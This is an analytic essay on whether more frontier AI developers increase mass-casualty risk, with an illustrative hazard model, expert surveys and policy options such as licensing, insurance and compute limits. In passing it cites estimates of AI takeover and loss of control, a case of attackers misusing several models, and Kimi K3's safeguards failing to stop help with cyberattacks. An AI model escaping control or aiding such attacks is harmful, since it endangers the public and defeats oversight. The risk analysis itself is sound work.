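Late entrants score worse on average, but a company's age is a weak explanation. Mistral and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights and work under different laws. The institute tries to account for the legal differences by explaining Chinese regulation to its reviewers. The index doesn't include Moonshot AI, one of the closest followers.

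Nobody has shown how differences in score relate to differences in hazard. If a company graded F were 20 times as hazardous as one graded C+, like the careless and careful developers in the model of independent accidents, three companies graded F would add far more risk than all the others combined. But if an F mostly meant that a company had published fewer documents, those three might add less risk than OpenAI, because their models are weaker and they run fewer of them.

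### Why a rising number of incidents proves little

AI near misses and the number of developers training models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have both risen since 2023, but growth in AI capability and use could explain the whole increase in near misses.

Companies have also started to search harder for incidents. If a developer had 100 incidents in each of two years but found 10 in the first and 80 in the second, its recorded total would rise eightfold. The reviews that followed the Hugging Face intrusion may have raised recorded totals in this way. California's reporting duties, which began in January 2026, gave companies another reason to keep records.

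Counting only near-frontier developers doesn't rescue the comparison. Their number has changed so little that there is hardly any variation from which to learn.

### Before and after a rival's surprise release

A better test would compare how developers behave just before and just after a competitor surprises them. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best released model at a much lower price, and few people in the industry had expected this so soon. If rivalry makes companies less careful, they should have spent less time on testing in the following months, published safety reports later or not at all, and brought releases forward.

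The comparison needs a control group, because testing times might have been falling anyway. One option is to compare models that compete directly with R1 with those that don't, such as image generators from the same companies. Suppose the average testing time fell from 60 to 35 days for the first group and from 40 to 30 days for the second. The estimated effect of the surprise would be:

(35 − 60) − (30 − 40) = −15 days

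Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without R1. Researchers could check this assumption by repeating the calculation for dates when no rival surprised anyone, and the result should be close to zero.

The main obstacle is the small number of releases. If testing times typically vary by 20 days around their average, and each of the four groups contains ten releases, the standard error is 20 × √(4/10), or about 13 days. A 15-day effect could then easily be due to chance, and only an effect of about 25 days or more would be statistically significant. A convincing study would need to combine many surprises, including ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

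Such a study would also measure the effect of a stronger competitor rather than of a higher N. R1 brought another developer close to the frontier, but other developers also learned from it a cheaper way to build reasoning models, which could have sped up releases even if DeepSeek had then shut down. Comparing surprise releases from newcomers with those from established rivals would help separate these effects. If only newcomers' releases changed how long other developers tested their models, that would suggest that N had an effect.

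### What is known about R1 and other surprises

A week after R1 appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is direct evidence that a rival affected OpenAI's timetable, although it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any tests. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had announced its approximate release date before R1 came out.

OpenAI's safety reports from that period show no clear change. The longest delay came before R1, when OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o 87 days after releasing the model in May 2024. It published the o1-preview report on the day of release in September. After R1, it published the o3-mini report on the day of release and the report on its research agent, Deep Research, 23 days after release. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March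 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later.

Testing times shrank, but the decline started too early for DeepSeek's R1 to be the whole cause. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, and that people involved blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week in May 2024, eight months before R1's release. Competition from Google and Anthropic could explain that earlier decline, as could better testing tools.

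Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how hard such cases are to interpret. In June 2026, after a rival had matched the withheld model's cyber abilities, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. The company may have released it because withholding Mythos Preview no longer kept the capability scarce, or because the safeguards were ready, and this case alone can't show which.

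According to the safety index, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. All four were within three months of the frontier in May. This fits the idea that close rivals abandon pledges that would slow them down, but most of the companies in the index that were further behind had never made such pledges.

OpenAI employees raised security concerns with senior management and the board, and some came away believing that the company cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to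 security work.

The employees' warnings began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, when it had fewer close rivals than it does now. Competition may explain why management was slow to fix the problems, but security was already lax before OpenAI had most of its competitors.

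## Combining the effects into an estimate

The incident record is too short to show whether more developers mean more disasters, so an estimate has to come from a model that combines the separate effects. The simplest useful one adds three yearly hazards of a mass-casualty incident:

h = A × (N/5)^α + M + C × (H/0.2)

- A is the hazard from accidents when there are five developers, and α sets how quickly it changes with the number of developers, N.
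- M is the hazard from misuse. Attackers need only one unprotected model, so M stops depending on N once somebody has released one.
- C is the hazard from failures that hit many users at once when there are five equal developers. It varies with H, the Herfindahl index of concentration, which is 0.2 for five equal developers.

Suppose that A, M and C are each 0.5 per cent a year, for a total of 1.5 per cent. These inputs are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Going from five equal developers to ten halves H, which cuts shared failures to 0.25 per cent. Misuse stays at 0.5 per cent, and accidents depend on α:

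| α | What it could mean | Accidents | Misuse | Shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ten developers divide up the same risky activity | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 1 | Each developer adds the same hazard | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 1.75% |
| 1.5 | Rivalry also makes each developer less careful | 1.41% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 2.16% |

Doubling the number of organisations cuts the risk from shared failures by 0.25 percentage points, so the total risk falls unless the accident risk grows by at least half. It grows by exactly half when 2^α = 1.5, or when α is about 0.58. For other inputs, doubling changes the total by A(2^α − 1) − C/2, where A is the accident risk and C is the shared-failure risk before doubling. If α is 1, doubling raises the total when A is more than half of C.

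### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The examples of independent accidents and rivalry give values of α above and below 0.58. If tripling the number of developers raises each developer's yearly chance of an accident from 1 to 1.5 per cent, α is about 1.4. If it makes developers more careful and lowers that chance to 0.5 per cent, α is about 0.4. If the chance stays at 1 per cent but nine-tenths of failures have a common cause, α is about 0.5.

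A single α may not be enough. The main racing results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when converted into hazards, imply an α of about 1.5 between two and three developers, about two-thirds between three and four, and zero between four and five.

The effect on total risk also depends on how many developers are added. Going from five equal developers to ten raises the total if α is above 0.58, but adding just a sixth raises it only if α is above about 0.85. With an α of 0.7, adding one developer to the original five lowers the total slightly, to 1.48 per cent, while adding five raises it to 1.56 per cent.

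Using the Herfindahl index also requires a strong assumption, that the chance of a failure killing or injuring more than 50 people grows with the square of the failing developer's market share. If that chance grows only in proportion to the share, ten small developers are together as dangerous as five larger ones. Shared failures then stay at 0.5 per cent, and doubling the number of developers raises the total for any α above zero.

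Suppose that A and C could each be anywhere from 0.05 to 5 per cent, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that α could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. Doubling the number of developers then raises the total in about 51 per cent of cases, so knowing only these ranges gives almost no idea whether ten developers are more dangerous than five.

### If misuse still depends on the count

M is constant only if attackers can already get a sufficiently dangerous model that lacks effective safeguards. This may be true for some cyberattacks, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with them. It is much less clear for biological weapons, where in 2025 AI helped novices in the laboratory too little for a trial to detect.

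Suppose instead that nobody has yet released a dangerous model, and that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of releasing one at a random time in the next two years. On average, attackers would have such a model for 5.3 of the 24 months with five developers and for 9.0 months with ten. If the risk from misuse is proportional to that time, it rises from 0.5 to 0.86 per cent when the number of developers doubles.

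| α | Total with ten developers, misuse fixed | Total with ten developers, misuse not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 1.61% |
| 1 | 1.75% | 2.11% |
| 1.5 | 2.16% | 2.52% |

All three totals in the last column are above the original 1.5 per cent. Doubling the number of organisations would avoid raising the risk only if total accidents fell by about 22 per cent, even though twice as many organisations could cause them. The case against new developers is therefore strongest before the first unprotected release. It is weaker afterwards, until the frontier reaches a more dangerous capability that nobody has yet released.

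### Better predictors than the count

A forecaster could look at several things besides N. The table compares what outsiders can measure about each one and what it would add for someone who already knew the others.

| Predictor | What outsiders can measure today | What it adds to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Test scores, mostly for released models | Whether AI can contribute to a mass-casualty incident at all |
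| Total exposure | Rough estimates of computing power and users, but not the hours that agents work | How many chances an accident has at that capability |
| The least careful developer's safeguards | The effort needed to defeat a released model's safeguards, but not how well a developer contains models in training | How easily an attacker can use the capability |
| Gap between the two leaders | The difference between their released models' scores | Perhaps how much they hurry |
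| Lag of open-weight models | Roughly four to seven months, depending on the test | How long defenders have before safeguards stop mattering |
| Developer count | Roughly six to eight within about six months of the frontier | The mistakes each new organisation makes and, combined with market shares, how far one failure spreads |

Capability is the most important predictor because the others matter little without it. Ten careless developers could not have caused an AI-assisted epidemic with the models of 2019. For accidents, exposure is probably the next most important. Once capability and exposure are known, the number of organisations adds information only about dangers that come with each organisation, such as an inexperienced security team.

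For misuse, N would explain even less once we account for the weakest safeguards and the open-weight lag. An attacker can also combine models from several developers. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. He then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help him find places to sell it. His choice of models probably mattered more than the number of developers, though more developers do give attackers more combinations to try.

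OpenAI's and Anthropic's best listed models were only about seven weeks apart in September 2026, but this gap is hard to interpret. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead makes the leader less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, two firms that are exactly level can both pause as long as their AI is not too far ahead of safety knowledge, and they race once it is. A forecaster would therefore need to know how far both companies' AI was ahead of safety knowledge, as well as how far apart the companies were.

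*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on this. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but exposed the player to a private risk, which varied across three versions of the game. Players took more risks when they fell behind. If companies behave similarly, the second-placed developer may be more dangerous than the leader, and a new developer could increase risk by pushing an established one down the ranking. However, the players risked only their own results, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated a danger to other people.

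Separating the effect of the number of organisations (N) from the effects of the other predictors would take a lot of data. If those predictors account for 90 per cent of the variation in N, the standard error of N's estimated effect is 1/√(1 − 0.9), or about 3.2, times what it would be if N varied independently. A researcher would need ten times as many observations to make up for this, and for now those observations would have to be near misses.

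### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

Experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks might cause by 2030 by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy.

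| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

Both sides of the dispute about N could cite these results. The experts rated racing between developers and states about as dangerous as the concentration of power and wealth, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. They expected precautions to reduce the danger from racing more than the danger from concentration. But the concentration category also covers inequality, so its score is not an estimate of the danger from having few developers.

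These figures cannot serve as inputs to the model because their severity levels don't match mass-casualty incidents. A $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, while an accident that injures 60 people is classed as "substantial" harm, two levels lower. The risks also overlap. If racing leads a company to release a model that helps build a weapon, the resulting disaster could belong to three of the four categories in the table, so adding the percentages would count it three times.

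The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The two forecasting tournaments they cite put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but under much stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths.

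Estimates of the chance that humans lose control of AI also vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* collects several: 75 per cent if AI progresses very rapidly with almost no safety effort, 25 per cent for an AI takeover before 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates cover different events and periods, so their range does not measure disagreement about a single question.

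On 9 October 2026, Curi reported in Axios that "many" industry insiders expected a major AI event within six to 12 months, the most alarming recent forecast of a first disaster. Curi also reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

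Axios did not name these insiders, say how many it had asked, or report a probability. OpenAI told Axios that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders may know about dangerous models that the public has never seen, but companies can also gain from persuading politicians that a crisis is near, because they want to shape the laws that would follow. An attack that shut down banks for a week could fulfil the forecast without injuring anyone.

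Other outlets repeated the forecast, which can make it look better supported than it is. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* attributes it to Axios. It also quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched". Notch's objection doesn't rule out a disaster caused by a more ordinary attack.

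None of these expert estimates depends on the number of developers. The Delphi study compared a future with extra precautions to one without them, and neither scenario specified how many developers there would be. The surveys on biological weapons asked how risk would change with AI capability and safeguards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates a different risk for each number of developers, but from assumed inputs rather than expert judgement.

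A future survey could fill this gap cheaply by asking each expert for the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties if three, six or 12 developers were near the frontier, holding capability and total use constant. A second set of questions could let capability change with competition. Asking separately about accidents, misuse and shared failures would show which part of the model the experts disagreed about.

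### A merger

Merging two of the five equal developers would lower N to four but leave the new company with 40 per cent of the market. If α is 1, the risk from accidents would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, while the risk from shared failures would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Total risk would rise from 1.5 to 1.6 per cent.

A merger of two very small developers has the opposite effect. If four developers each have 23 per cent of the market and two each have 4 per cent, merging the smallest two lowers the risk from accidents by 0.1 percentage points and raises the risk from shared failures by less than 0.01 points. A competition authority that cared only about this kind of risk would be more willing to approve mergers between small developers than between large ones.

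A merger might not reduce accidents if the merged company kept both teams and ran the same experiments. It could also create a new danger sooner if it pooled its chips to train a larger model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only under some conditions.

### A licence for a new developer

A sixth developer with a typical hazard and 2 per cent of the market would raise the total risk to 1.58 per cent, because it would add as much accident risk as a typical developer while barely reducing market concentration. If its hazard were a third of the average and it had as many users as each of the others, the total would fall to 1.45 per cent. A licensing authority should therefore consider how safe an applicant is and whether it could take business from the largest companies.

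Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list "cautious public entry" among the policies that can help in some circumstances. A government-backed developer could put safety ahead of speed and still give users an alternative. But its staff might come under pressure to catch up with private rivals, and the government would gain direct control of advanced AI.

Established companies might persuade the licensing authority to demand safeguards that only they can afford, which would protect their market share without making anyone safer. The authority might also approve a careful applicant that later publishes its model's weights. One such release could increase misuse more than the licence conditions had reduced accidents, so the conditions would have to cover releases too.

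### A limit on compute

A limit on the compute used for AI research mainly lowers A, the accident hazard, by slowing the growth of capability and giving safety research time to catch up. Without a limit, each company in the three-company scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* spends 50 per cent of its compute on research. The best common limit that delays the final stage by no more than a year cuts that share to 7.7 per cent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

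In that calculation, the chips no longer used for research serve customers instead. More hospitals and power companies might then depend on existing models, which would raise C even as A fell. A limit on the size of each training run would also let followers catch up with the leaders, so N could rise. As algorithms improved, a fixed limit would hold back capability less every year, and it would do little to restrain developers in countries that had not adopted it.

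### Mandatory insurance

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more. Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year. The precaution would save society $2.5 billion a year on average but save the company only $0.25 billion. If the law required $250 billion of insurance, priced according to risk, the precaution would cut the company's annual premium by $1.25 billion, so the company would save money by taking it.

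Insurance would therefore reduce A, especially for careless developers, who would pay the most. But it can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

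Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covers them all, which would give each a reason to watch the others. The law would not let a developer set up its own insurance subsidiary instead. Trout warns against a broad requirement with low standards, because insurers in other industries have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

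If a single insurer misjudged a safety technique and required every developer to use it, a flaw in that technique could affect all of them at once. High premiums could also drive out small developers that were no more dangerous than large ones. For disasters too costly to cover, the insurer's monitoring would be far more important than its ability to pay claims.

### An antitrust exemption for safety agreements

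Letting competitors agree on safety measures could lower α by reducing the pressure to hurry. With ten developers, cutting α from 1.5 to 1 lowers the total from 2.16 to 1.75 per cent. But if the agreement led all ten to adopt the same flawed safeguard, and so doubled shared failures to 0.5 per cent, the total would rise to 2.0 per cent, reversing more than half of the reduction.

American law already leaves some room for such agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. It adds that the signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and that these meetings may still raise antitrust concerns. An exemption could allow agreements on safety standards and the pace of research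 while keeping agreements on prices and output illegal.

Agreements that protect the public would be hard to distinguish from agreements that limit competition, because a promise to delay a new model can protect the public while also sparing every company the cost of competing with that model. Any company that secretly broke the promise would improve its chance of leading the market, so the exemption would do little without inspection.

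Better inspection might backfire at first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the firms only partly trust each other, faster detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting and can prevent an outcome in which both would have stopped immediately. If detection is fast enough, that outcome becomes possible again. An exemption that allowed companies to exchange occasional reports could therefore achieve less than one that also gave inspectors continuous access.
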